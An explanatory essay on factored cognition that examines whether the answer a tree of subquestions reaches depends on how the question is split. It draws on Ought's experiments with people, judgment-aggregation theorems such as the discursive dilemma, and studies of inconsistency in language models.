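# Does the answer depend on how the question is split? Decomposition choice in factored cognition

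## What is factored cognition, and what does it mean for an answer to depend on the split?

Factored cognition is a method of answering hard questions by dividing them into small, mostly independent pieces. Each piece goes to a separate worker, either a person or an AI model, who sees little of the rest, and a further step combines the workers' answers into one. The method comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. A model that learns only from final results may reach them in ways nobody can follow. If people write out their reasoning in small steps, others can check the steps and a model can learn to imitate them.

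Most hard questions can be sensibly divided in more than one way. Someone asking why an empire fell could divide the question by century or by cause. If the final answer changes with the division, then it depends partly on the choices of whoever divided the question.

*Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit that tried the method on human participants, introduces it with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could look up facts and do some sums, but you couldn't learn enough physics to describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Suppose you could also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself during those 15 minutes. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and has 15 minutes of its own, but it runs so fast that you see its answer at once. If every copy also has 100 copies of its own, the two layers contain 10,100 assistants.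 Although nobody works for more than 15 minutes, together they provide roughly 2,500 hours of thought, and a third layer takes the total past 250,000 hours.

The copies form a tree, with the original question at the top. A *node* is one worker, human or model, answering one question in that tree. A *split*, or decomposition, is a set of subquestions for a question together with the rule for combining their answers, and *recomposition* is combining them. In the software that Ought described in a May 2018 talk, each node was a "workspace" where a user could reply to a question, take notes, or ask subquestions within a budget. Every subquestion went to a different user, who saw only what the question contained. Because of this isolation, no node can notice that another split would have led to a different answer.

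Users of that software chose their own splits as they went, but a split can also be fixed beforehand. In a 2022 tutorial for programmers, also titled *Factored Cognition*, Ought uses "recipes" to mean programs that describe how to break down a task. In both cases, the person, model or procedure that picks the split is the *decomposer*.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the same tree with no bottom layer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano 2018, first posted in 2016) through a human named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as a precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment". The definition doesn't include a method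 for splitting questions, so the human at each node chooses the split. A commenter named Vaniver pointed out that Hugh makes no progress if he passes each question on unchanged, but he can answer the questions within his reach and divide those that are too complicated. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, described HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the human and the time each human gets to think. These two parameters determine the split, so even a small change in Hugh that led him to divide a question differently would give a different HCH.

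### One frog, two totals

In a 2019 update on its work, Ought gave an example of a split. The question is how many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog from New Guinea less than 8 millimetres long. The subquestions are the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, and the recomposition rule is to divide the first by the second. Suppose one node answers 30 cubic millimetres and the other answers 3,000 cubic micrometres. (These figures, and those in the table below, are invented but plausible.) The tree's answer is then 10 million cells.

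Another decomposer might go through the body part by part, ask for the number of cells in each, and add them up.

| Part of the frog | Volume (mm³) | Volume of a typical cell (µm³) | Cells (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 12 | 60,000 | 0.2 |
| Skin | 4 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Gut, liver and other organs | 6 | 1,000 | 6 |
| Blood cells | 2 | 400 | 5 |
| Brain and nerves | 2 | 400 | 5 |
| Bone, cartilage, fluid between cells | 4 | mostly not cells | 0.3 |
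| Whole frog | 30 | | 20.5 |

The second split gives twice as many cells as the first for the same frog, with the same volume of 30 cubic millimetres, though no node in either tree made an obvious mistake. The first split would also have given 20.5 million if its second node had answered "about 1,460", which is the volume of frog per cell in the table. But a node that sees only "what is the volume of a cell in this frog?" has little reason to weight its answer toward blood and nerve cells.

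Ought collected questions like this one and used human demonstrations to train GPT-2, an early language model, to propose splits. The model matched the human's decomposition steps 15% of the time. This is low, but a split that differs from the human's may still be good.

Biologists have met the same problem when estimating the number of cells in the human body. In *How Many Cells Are In Your Body?*, the science writer Zimmer (2013) describes three ways to do it. Dividing a man's weight by the mean weight of a cell gives 70 trillion cells, while dividing his volume by the mean volume of a cell gives 15 trillion. A research team that made separate estimates for each organ and cell type arrived at a total of 37.2 trillion.

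Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016), in *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, showed why an "average cell" is hard to define. Red blood cells are tiny and make up 84% of the count, while fat and muscle cells make up 75% of the body's cell mass but about 0.2% of the count. Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The human cell count and size distribution*, found that cell sizes span seven orders of magnitude across some 400 cell types in 60 tissues.

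The parallel is imperfect, partly because these researchers could see the whole problem, which nodes in a tree cannot. Also, when Sender and colleagues did the calculation by mass, they reported a range of 10 to 100 trillion, which includes their count of 30 trillion by cell type, so whether the two splits disagree depends on how exact an answer the asker wants.

### Stating the question exactly

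Let q be the question, d the split, and A(q,d) the answer at the top of the tree. The issue is whether A(q,d₁) = A(q,d₂) when d₁ and d₂ are both reasonable splits of q. Yes-or-no answers are equal if they give the same verdict. Numerical answers are equal if they agree within a chosen tolerance. The two frog totals differ if the tolerance is 10%, but agree if the asker only wants the order of magnitude. For free text, someone has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

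For some questions, arithmetic guarantees that different splits give the same answer. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of 351 × 5019, with 300 × 5019 as a possible subquestion. Adding 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 to that gives 1,761,669. Splitting 5019 instead, into 351 × 5000 and 351 × 19, gives the same total. Because multiplication distributes over addition, all correct splits of this kind give the same answer, provided the nodes multiply correctly. No comparable law guarantees this for a question like "Why did the protagonist crash the car?"

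d can mean the split of the top question only, or every split in the tree. If it means only the top split, and the lower splits are chosen during each run, two runs with the same d may divide the lower questions differently. Any resulting variation in the answers counts as chance, even though splits caused it. A study that fixes the whole tree and a study that fixes only the top split can therefore report different amounts of dependence for the same system.

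### Other reasons an answer changes

Suppose two trees with different splits return different answers. The split may have nothing to do with it.

Two totals may differ because the subquestions were answered differently, even when the split is nearly the same. Sender and colleagues counted largely the same cell types as the earlier body-wide count, but got 30 trillion cells instead of 37 trillion. Among other changes, they put the brain's glial cells at 85 billion instead of 3 trillion, because newer research had found about one glial cell per neuron rather than the ten assumed by the older convention.

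The same split can be worded in different ways. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made changes to benchmark questions that should not matter, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. A single such change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. They count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. Applying this test to each subquestion can distinguish a rewording from a new split. "How big is a cell in this frog?" and "What is the size of one of this frog's cells?" belong to the same split. "What volume of frog is there per cell?" belongs to a different one because its correct answer is different.

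*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) instructs a model acting as judge to treat two decompositions as equivalent if they would lead to the same final answer. This is a sensible way to grade a model's split against a reference, but it can't be used here. Two splits that led to different answers would by definition not be equivalent, so there would be nothing to investigate.

Chance also affects the answer, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and people's performance varies from day to day. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of model accounted for 51% of the variance in the number of ideas produced, the prompt for 4%, and repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt for 34%. For the quality of the output, the prompt accounted for 36% and resampling for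 11%. Chance probably has less effect on yes-or-no questions than on creative tasks, but there is no reason to assume that its share is ever zero.

### Rerun noise and the split effect

An experimenter can hold the nodes and the wording fixed. Chance usually has to be measured, which means running the same split more than once. *Rerun noise* is how often the answer changes between two runs of one split with the same kind of node. The *split effect* is what remains after subtracting it:

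split effect = P(answers differ between two splits) − P(answers differ between two runs of one split)

The two splits may be unequally noisy, so the fair baseline is the average of their rerun noise. With that baseline and independent runs, the formula simplifies. Let p(a) be the probability that the first split yields answer a, and r(a) the probability that the second does. Two runs of different splits differ with probability 1 − Σ p(a)r(a). The average rerun noise is 1 − ½ Σ [p(a)² + r(a)²]. Subtracting the second from the first leaves ½ Σ [p(a) − r(a)]². So for answers that fall into distinct categories the true split effect is never negative, and it is zero only when the two splits produce every answer equally often. (An estimate from a handful of runs can still dip below zero by luck.)

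If one split of a yes-or-no question yields "yes" in 90% of runs and another does in 80%, a run of the first and a run of the second will give different answers 26% of the time. Most of that disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, because two runs of the first split differ 18% of the time and two runs of the second differ 32% of the time, an average of 25%. The split effect is the remaining one percentage point. If the second split instead yields "yes" in 30% of runs, the two splits give different answers 66% of the time, while two runs of the same split differ 30% of the time on average, so the split effect is 36 points.

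A study that runs each split once can measure how often answers change between splits, but not how often they change when the same split is run again. It therefore can't show how much of the change the split caused. Romanou and colleagues had the same problem when measuring the effect of wording. They had only one run per prompt, so they describe their figure as an upper bound.

The missing term can be very large. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked for things like the top five reasons people wrote in. In one arm, the split was always ten batches of 100 comments, with one worker per batch and a final call to combine the results. They measured "theme churn", which is 0 when two runs list the same themes and 1 when they share none. Average churn across ten runs per question was 0.841,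 which means about one theme in common between two lists of five. Without any split it was 0.765. Anyone who compared one run using batches of 100 with one using batches of 200 would have seen the themes change almost completely and might well have blamed the batch size. Open-ended summaries are a hard case, and the figure depends on how strictly one matches theme names. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) makes a similar point about evaluations in general, that conclusions can change when only the sample drawn is different.

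More runs reduce only one of the two terms. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which shrinks when you average more runs of a single design, from the effects of fixed choices such as the model or the scoring method, which shrink only when you average across designs. A split that the experimenter fixes in advance behaves like one of these fixed choices. A thousand runs that divide the frog's volume by its cell volume will give a more stable estimate near 10 million, but they won't reveal that counting by body part would have given 20 million.

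### Dependence is not the same as inaccuracy

Most research on splitting questions tests whether it makes answers more accurate than leaving the question whole. In examples from *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, splitting helped GPT 5.1 with a question about when the first location of the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened, and hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro on one about the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite. These comparisons are between one split and no split, so they don't show what a different split would have done.

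Accuracy scores don't show whether answers depend on the split. Two splits that each get 80% of a set of questions right could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or they could fail on entirely different questions and disagree on 40% of the set. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, since both frog totals would be wrong if the frog's volume were really 20 cubic millimetres.

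## Why can two reasonable splits of one question give different answers?

If a question has exactly one correct answer, two splits of it must agree when each of them meets four conditions:

- *Coverage.* Together, the subquestions contain everything the original question asks.
- *Valid recomposition.* If every subquestion gets its correct answer, the rule for combining them produces the correct answer to the original question.
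- *Context.* Each node sees whatever it needs to understand its question as the decomposer meant it.
- *Correct nodes.* Each node answers its question correctly.

To see why, start at the bottom of the tree. The nodes there understand their questions and answer them correctly. A valid rule turns those answers into a correct answer one level up, and the same reasoning applies at every level to the top. Both trees therefore end with the correct answer, and there is only one. (Coverage is strictly speaking part of validity, because no rule can recover something that no subquestion asked about. But a missing subquestion and a bad rule need different repairs, so it helps to keep them apart.)

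Two splits can agree without meeting the conditions, for instance if both trees contain the same mistake. But if they disagree, either at least one tree fails a condition or the question has more than one defensible answer.

### How each condition fails

Coverage is probably the easiest condition to break without noticing. Suppose someone asks whether it is cheaper to drive to the airport or take the train. One decomposer asks for the cost of petrol (£15) and the train fare (£40), and the tree's answer is to drive. Another also asks for the cost of a week's parking (£70), and the tree's answer is to take the train, even though every node in both trees answered correctly.

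Gaps can also appear partway through, when later subquestions depend on earlier answers. Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, split 50 questions from each of eight datasets by hand and gave the subquestions to GPT-3 and a smaller model. Some errors arose because the first subquestion called for a list and the model's list was incomplete. If the list left out the right answer, later steps could not recover it.

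Even when the subquestions cover the whole question, a bad rule for combining their answers can produce a wrong result. If a car drives out at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h, averaging the two speeds gives 45 km/h. Dividing the total distance by the total time gives the correct average speed, 40 km/h.

Some subquestions presuppose something false. Suppose a shop's owner asks whether to replace the manager, and profits have risen since the manager arrived. If a decomposer asks "Have profits risen or fallen since the manager arrived?", the answer counts in the manager's favour. But "What did the manager do that made profits fall?" has no correct answer. A node that can't see the accounts will probably list some plausible mistakes, and the node above will take the list as evidence. The lower node could instead reply that it has no evidence of a fall, but then the recomposition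 rule has to allow for that reply.

A split can lose context even when every subquestion is sensible. Suppose a film review contains these two sentences: "The lead actor is a marvel. He can stand still for ninety minutes without once seeming alive." If each sentence goes to a separate node, one node will report praise and the other an insult, so the review will come out as mixed. A node that sees both sentences will report that the reviewer disliked the performance. Ought's experiments with people had this kind of problem with a misleading quotation. Missing context caused a different problem for Patel and colleagues on a set of multiple-choice questions about facts. They had written the subquestions without reference to the context, and some were so open-ended that the models struggled to answer them.

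Finally, the question may be ill-defined, so that each split makes it precise in a different way. For example, the answer to "Which South American capital is the highest?" depends on what counts as Bolivia's capital, because the constitutional capital is Sucre but the government sits in La Paz. A split that starts by finding each country's constitutional capital gives Quito, at about 2,850 metres. One that starts by finding each country's seat of government gives La Paz, at about 3,600 metres. Better nodes wouldn't remove the disagreement, because each answer is correct for its own version of the question. Questions such as "Was the policy a success?" can be made precise in far more ways.

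### How node errors add up

Nodes make mistakes even in a tree that meets every other condition, and the split determines how many chances they have to do so. The *weakest-link rule* accepts a claim only if the nodes accept every part of it. Suppose each node judges its part correctly with probability a, and errors are independent. A true claim with n parts is then accepted with probability aⁿ. A claim with exactly one false part is accepted with probability (1 − a)aⁿ⁻¹, because one node must be wrong and all the others right. For a = 0.95, these probabilities are as follows:

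| Number of parts | Chance of accepting a true claim | Chance of accepting a claim with one false part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.043 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.023 |

Both columns fall as the number of parts rises, so a finer split moves verdicts towards "false" even though no node has changed. Going from two parts to eight rejects another 24 true claims in every 100 but catches only about one more false claim in every 100.

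Most of the disagreement between splits is random variation between runs. On a true claim, a run with two parts and a run with eight parts give different verdicts 37% of the time. But two runs of the same split differ 31% of the time on average, so changing the split adds only about 6 percentage points.

Other rules for combining answers have different effects. Suppose the question is whether a contract contains a penalty clause, and the final answer is "yes" if any node finds one in its part. If the contract has no such clause, the false alarm rate is 10% when it is split into two parts and 34% when it is split into eight.

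This assumes that a node is equally accurate on large and small parts, but people usually split a question because they expect the small parts to be easier. With eight parts, nodes would need to be right 98.7% of the time to accept true claims as often as they do with two parts at 95%. Whether they reach that depends on the node as well as the split. Patel and colleagues suggest that the smaller of their two models would do better with finer pieces, whereas GPT-3 might not need them. On two of their datasets, they found no direct relation between the number of subquestions and performance, since each extra piece simplifies the work but adds another chance of error.

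When a question is split into more steps, the individual steps can also be harder. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 work through nested arithmetic expressions one step at a time. Its accuracy was 66% with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. If each level had lowered it by the same proportion, accuracy would have been about 44% with two levels and 29% with three, so the individual steps must also have become less reliable. When each function called several others, accuracy fell even faster, from 22% to 5.7% to 0.9%. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was very bad at arithmetic, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers. Studies of automated fact-checking have since measured how verdicts change with granularity in more realistic cases.

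### When nodes make the same mistakes

Nodes are unlikely to err independently, especially if they are all copies of one model. Even different models share biases if their training data overlap, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that full independence is unattainable.

In an extreme case, every node accepts everything in 5% of runs, every node rejects everything in another 5%, and every node is right in the remaining 90%. Each node still judges its part correctly 95% of the time, whether the part is true or false. But the tree now accepts a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, however many parts the claim has, so granularity no longer affects accuracy.

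Real trees are likely to fall in between. Whatever the correlation, nodes that are 95% accurate will accept a true two-part claim with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, and a true eight-part claim with a probability between 0.60 and 0.95. Node accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how much a finer split will change the verdict.

Independent slips mostly produce noise between reruns, but a false belief that persists across runs can make the answer depend entirely on whether a split includes a question that relies on it. Suppose every copy of a model wrongly believes that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. A tree that asks about pregnancy will get the answer wrong every time, while a tree that reaches the answer by another route may get it right every time. In that case, there would be no rerun noise, and the split effect would be 100 points.

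### Estimates that nodes multiply or add

Numerical errors compound differently. Suppose that a tree multiplies several estimates, each typically too high or too low by a factor of two, and that the errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale the errors add, and their typical size grows with the square root of the number of estimates. A product of four estimates is therefore typically off by a factor of four, and a product of nine by a factor of eight. If all the errors point the same way, they don't cancel at all, and four of them multiply the answer by 16. Shared leniency made the number of parts irrelevant under the weakest-link rule, but a shared tendency to overestimate makes long products worse. (If the rule divides one estimate by another, the shared error cancels.)

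Sums are less sensitive to an error in one estimate, at least when no single term dominates. In the table for the frog *Paedophryne amauensis*, doubling the volume of a muscle cell lowers the total only from 20.5 million cells to 20.4 million. In the tree that divides the frog's volume by the volume of one cell, doubling the cell's volume halves the answer, from 10 million to 5 million. Two decomposers who rely on equally good nodes can therefore get very different answers because one divided and the other added.

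Losing context is especially risky when a tree multiplies probabilities. Suppose Saturday and Sunday each have a 30% chance of rain, but Sunday's chance rises to 60% if Saturday is wet. The probability of rain on both days is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A node given only the question "Will it rain on Sunday?" will answer 0.3, so the tree will calculate 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, half the correct figure.

Splitting a question can change the answer even when the parts only need to be added. If A and B can't both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B, so asking about the whole or about the parts should make no difference. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session, much as in a tree of isolated nodes. In an example they describe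 as particularly incoherent, the model gave a probability of 0.8167 for one range, but 0.4000 and 0.3833 for its two halves, which add up to 0.7833.

One study measured incoherence by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. This profit averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model and about 20% for the least coherent. The models' accuracy varied much less, so two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much their answers depend on the way a question is split.

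The direction of the error also varies between models. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested models by asking separately whether each of three labels applied, when exactly one did. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14 for a model called Jev and 0.71 for Qwen3.8-27B. A tree that summed such answers would tend to overestimate with Jev and underestimate with Qwen.

Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, found a related problem in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. One question was where a guitar was in relation to a dog. The model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98, but when the researchers merged that option with "bottom right", the merged option got only 0.31. Merging options caused an average drop of 11.5 percentage points in the smallest model and 5.4 in the largest.

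People's probability judgments also depend on how a question is split. According to *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009), people usually judge an event more probable when a description unpacks it into two cases, but less probable when one of those cases is unlikely and the other is just "the rest". Because these effects run in opposite directions, no fixed correction could undo both.

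### When the nodes vote

One remedy for unreliable nodes is ensembling, which means giving each piece to several nodes and combining their answers, for example by majority vote. If errors are independent, the majority of three nodes that are each 95% accurate is right 99.3% of the time. A true claim split into eight parts is then accepted with probability 0.94 instead of 0.66.

But voting also makes the answer depend on the split in a new way, even if every voter is consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

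| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Now suppose a tree has to decide whether the defendant must pay damages, and all three judges agree that the other party lost money. One decomposer asks "Is the defendant liable?" and "Was there a loss?" The judges vote 2–1 against liability, so the defendant pays nothing. Another asks "Was there a valid contract?", "Was there a breach?" and "Was there a loss?" A majority votes "yes" on each question, so the defendant pays. The judges held the same opinions throughout, and none contradicted themselves. This is the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars described it in the 1980s, though *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) finds earlier versions from 1922 and 1952.

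Two splits can conflict even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. The sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the measure would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these conditions but doubts a different third one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet every condition has a 2–1 majority, so a tree that settles each condition by majority vote would give the answer that they should make the sacrifice.

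In a tree, different nodes usually answer each question, so no single node votes on both the contract and the breach. The gap still appears, for example, when each question goes to new nodes drawn at random from a large pool in which each judge's opinions are shared by a third of the nodes.

| Nodes per question | Chance of "liable" when voting on contract and breach | Chance of "liable" when voting on liability |
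|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 101 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |

The split effect is about 1 percentage point with one node per question, about 8 points with three, and almost 100 with 101. Adding voting nodes makes each split's answers more repeatable, but it also increases the difference between the two splits. Someone who judged the tree by how well its answers repeat would therefore think it had improved.

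Majorities can accept every part of a claim but reject the whole, and this takes less disagreement on each part as the number of parts grows. If fewer than a quarter of voters reject each of two parts, then fewer than half reject at least one part, so a majority must accept the whole claim. With k parts, the same argument needs support of more than 1 − 1/(2k) for every part, which is about 94% for eight parts. If each of the eight parts has 93% support, a majority can still reject the whole claim.

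### List and Pettit's impossibility result

Replacing majority voting with a cleverer procedure doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit considered two or more people who judge at least two basic propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept every proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). A procedure turns these individual judgments into judgments for the group. List and Pettit required three things of it:

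- *Universal domain.* The procedure works for every possible combination of such people.
- *Anonymity.* Everyone's judgments count equally.
- *Systematicity.* The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They proved that no procedure with these three properties can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. The theorem also applies to rules that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity, because those rules have all three properties.

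Factored cognition usually avoids inconsistency within a tree by giving up systematicity. The nodes vote only on the questions at the bottom of the tree, and the recomposition rules derive every other answer, whatever a vote on the higher questions would have shown. List and Pettit call this the priority strategy. It makes the answers in a tree consistent with one another, as long as the questions at the bottom are logically independent. But someone has to decide which propositions come first, and in factored cognition that decision is the split. Two trees that split the same question differently can therefore give inconsistent answers, even when each tree is consistent.

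Some problems also have no obvious set of propositions to decide first. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that voting on premises requires dividing the propositions into premises and conclusions, which isn't always feasible. The law supplies this division in a contract case, but no comparable rule does so for a question about the fall of an empire.

### List's model of path-dependence

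List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studied the related question of whether the order of decisions matters. In his model, a person or group considers propositions one at a time. They give each proposition the verdict they would give if they considered it alone, unless their earlier decisions already settle it, in which case they accept what follows from those decisions. The process is path-dependent if different orders lead to different outcomes, and strongly so if one order leads them to accept a proposition that they reject under another.

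An earlier version, List (2002), describes a three-member government in which whoever sets the order of the votes can change the result. Two members support higher spending on education, two on health care and two on defence. All three members agree that making all the increases would require higher taxes, which none of them wants. If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out a tax rise, accepts the increases for education and health care, and then has to refuse the one for defence. If it votes on spending first, it accepts all three increases and then has to raise taxes.

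List proved that strong path-dependence arises exactly when the initial dispositions can't all be true together. An individual can avoid it by being consistent, but a group may not be able to, because its majority verdicts can conflict even when every member is consistent. He also showed that no voting rule can always avoid path-dependence if it treats all propositions alike and all members alike, accepts any combination of individually consistent views, and always produces a verdict on every proposition.

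One way to avoid this conflict is to drop the last requirement. Let m be the number of propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one. If the group accepts a proposition only when more than (m − 1)/m of its members do, no two orders can lead to contradictory outcomes. In the contract case m is 3, so a proposition needs more than two-thirds of the votes. With three judges the vote must be unanimous, and these judges disagree on all three propositions, so the court would reach no verdict on any of them.

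A tree whose nodes are ensembles resembles a path that starts with the questions at the bottom and ends with the question at the top. A different split puts different propositions at the start of the path. If the decomposer reads some answers before choosing the next subquestion, the order can matter within a single split as well. The theorems establish only that some combinations of opinions cause trouble, not how often real ensembles will run into it. If the voters are copies of one model that nearly always agree, such trouble may be rare. List also showed that majority voting causes no conflict if the voters can be lined up from left to right so that, on every proposition, those in favour all stand on one side of those against.

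### Where the voting results do not apply

The theorems concern yes-or-no judgments, but averaging probabilities can cause similar trouble. Suppose one node gives P a probability of 0.9, and gives Q a probability of 0.1 if P is true. A second node reverses the two numbers. Both nodes put the probability of "P and Q" at 0.09, so the average of their answers is also 0.09. If the tree instead averages the answers to each subquestion and multiplies the averages, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, almost three times the probability both nodes agree on.

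Open-ended questions fall outside the theorems for a more basic reason: they may have no majority answer. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) shows how votes scatter as the number of possible answers grows. In 1,500 clinical cases with more than 100 possible diagnoses, a vote among 20 models was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Two splits of an open-ended question may well give different answers, but the theorems don't predict when.

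The discursive dilemma also requires at least two voters, so it can't arise with one node per question if all the nodes share the same consistent opinions. But few people are perfectly consistent, and *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the path-dependence model to one person. It uses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. When the description mentioned only lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain programme. When it mentioned only deaths, 78% of another group chose the gamble.

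Gold and List suggest that a person may hold two principles at once. One is that it is wrong to risk saving nobody when some people could be saved for certain. The other is that it is wrong to condemn some people to certain death when there is a chance that everyone will live. Each is plausible alone, but here they require opposite choices. On Gold and List's account, the person's answer can flip only if their opinions are inconsistent in this hidden way and the two descriptions lead them to consider the principles in a different order.

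The decomposer's wording of the subquestions can change the tree's final answer. For a choice between two programmes, the decomposer might ask which one is certain to save lives, and whether it is acceptable to gamble with lives that could be saved. In a different split, the decomposer might ask which programme is certain to let people die, and whether that is acceptable when everyone might live. Copies of the same person could answer all four questions sincerely, and the two trees would still lead to different programmes.

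## What have experiments with people shown?

Ought ran the best-known experiments on factored cognition with people, beginning in 2018. It wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems in small pieces at all, so it had little reason to give two groups the same question split in different ways. One of its studies, from January 2020, came close to making that comparison. Psychologists had made it directly decades earlier, but with much simpler questions and for other purposes.

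### Mosaic and Relay

In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, a web app for breaking questions into trees of subquestions. Each session had 7 to 10 participants, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A participant saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could give part of that time to a subquestion.

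Few of the trees reached an answer. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours, which was longer than a session. Ought believed the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and tentatively judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

To save time, Ought added "oracles" to Mosaic. These participants had full background information and no time limit, and they directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether decomposition could work. Using oracles hides any effect that dividing those subquestions differently might have had.

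The participants chose their own splits and had no settled method. They collected strategies and norms in a shared document, such as whether to return time that a subtree could not use, but they did not yet follow these norms consistently. A second group might well have divided the same passages differently. In the session that Ought described in most detail, the participants built only one tree for each of five questions, so there is no second answer to compare with the first.

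In Relay, which ran from September to November 2018, programmers worked on problems in sequence rather than in a tree. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some code. Each person had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed the work to someone who had not seen it before. In December, Ought reported 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, of which participants had solved four. *Solving math problems by relay*, a later account by Goldhaber and Evans, reports 103 players and 48 hours of total work, and also counts four solved problems.

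These players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The 281 ten-minute attempts came to about 70 minutes of work per problem on average, so some chains may have failed only because they stopped too early.

A chain does have something like a split, because the early players choose an approach and the later ones inherit it. On the problem "Pandigital Step Numbers", 41 people worked one after another, and a single wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. On "A Scoop of Blancmange", 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which counted as unsolved because Project Euler requires an exact match.

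One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So the way earlier players divided the remaining work could determine whether the next player got anything done in ten minutes. But neither account compares two chains that approached the same problem differently. Goldhaber, who led the project, later said it was hard to conclude much from the failures, since the choice of problems, the teams and the software could each have caused them.

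### Checking answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched to *factored evaluation*, which splits the work of checking a finished answer instead of the work of producing it. One reason was that checking is often easier, as with a Sudoku. Another was that producing an answer to any interesting question had required extremely large trees.

The new experiments were a game with a judge and two experts. The judge had to decide what the reviewer of an album on the music site Pitchfork thought of it, but could read at most 650 characters. The experts had read the whole review, and each proposed an answer. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge into choosing a wrong answer, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each started a new round in which a different judge chose between the experts' answers to it.

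The judges' questions were the split. Ought had hoped that good strategies for choosing them would emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies that participants tried worked only for this game or for Pitchfork reviews. Four of the proposals were:

- Divide each answer into separate claims, and have the experts provide evidence for every claim.
- Have the experts state how probable it is that each answer is the better one, and which parts of it are likely to mislead.
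- Have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, and then check the two arguments.
- Ask the experts which procedure to use for the decision, and follow it.

These strategies split the same question in four ways, so comparing them could have shown directly whether the verdict depends on the split. Ought concluded that none of them seemed sufficient alone, but did not report whether they led judges to the same verdicts.

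Running all four on a single review would have taken a lot of work. One tree, which Ought called an extreme example, grew for more than two months without producing an answer at the top. By then it contained 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. To get trees to finish, the researchers introduced a version of the game in which the experts agree to explore only one path down the tree and concede the rest. The verdict then depends on that path, which presumably makes the choice of path more important.

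### The same claims at three depths

Ought then stopped having participants invent strategies and tested fixed arguments instead. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published in January 2020, it had people judge the same claims in three forms with different numbers of steps. Of Ought's experiments with people, this one comes closest to testing whether the answer depends on how the question is split.

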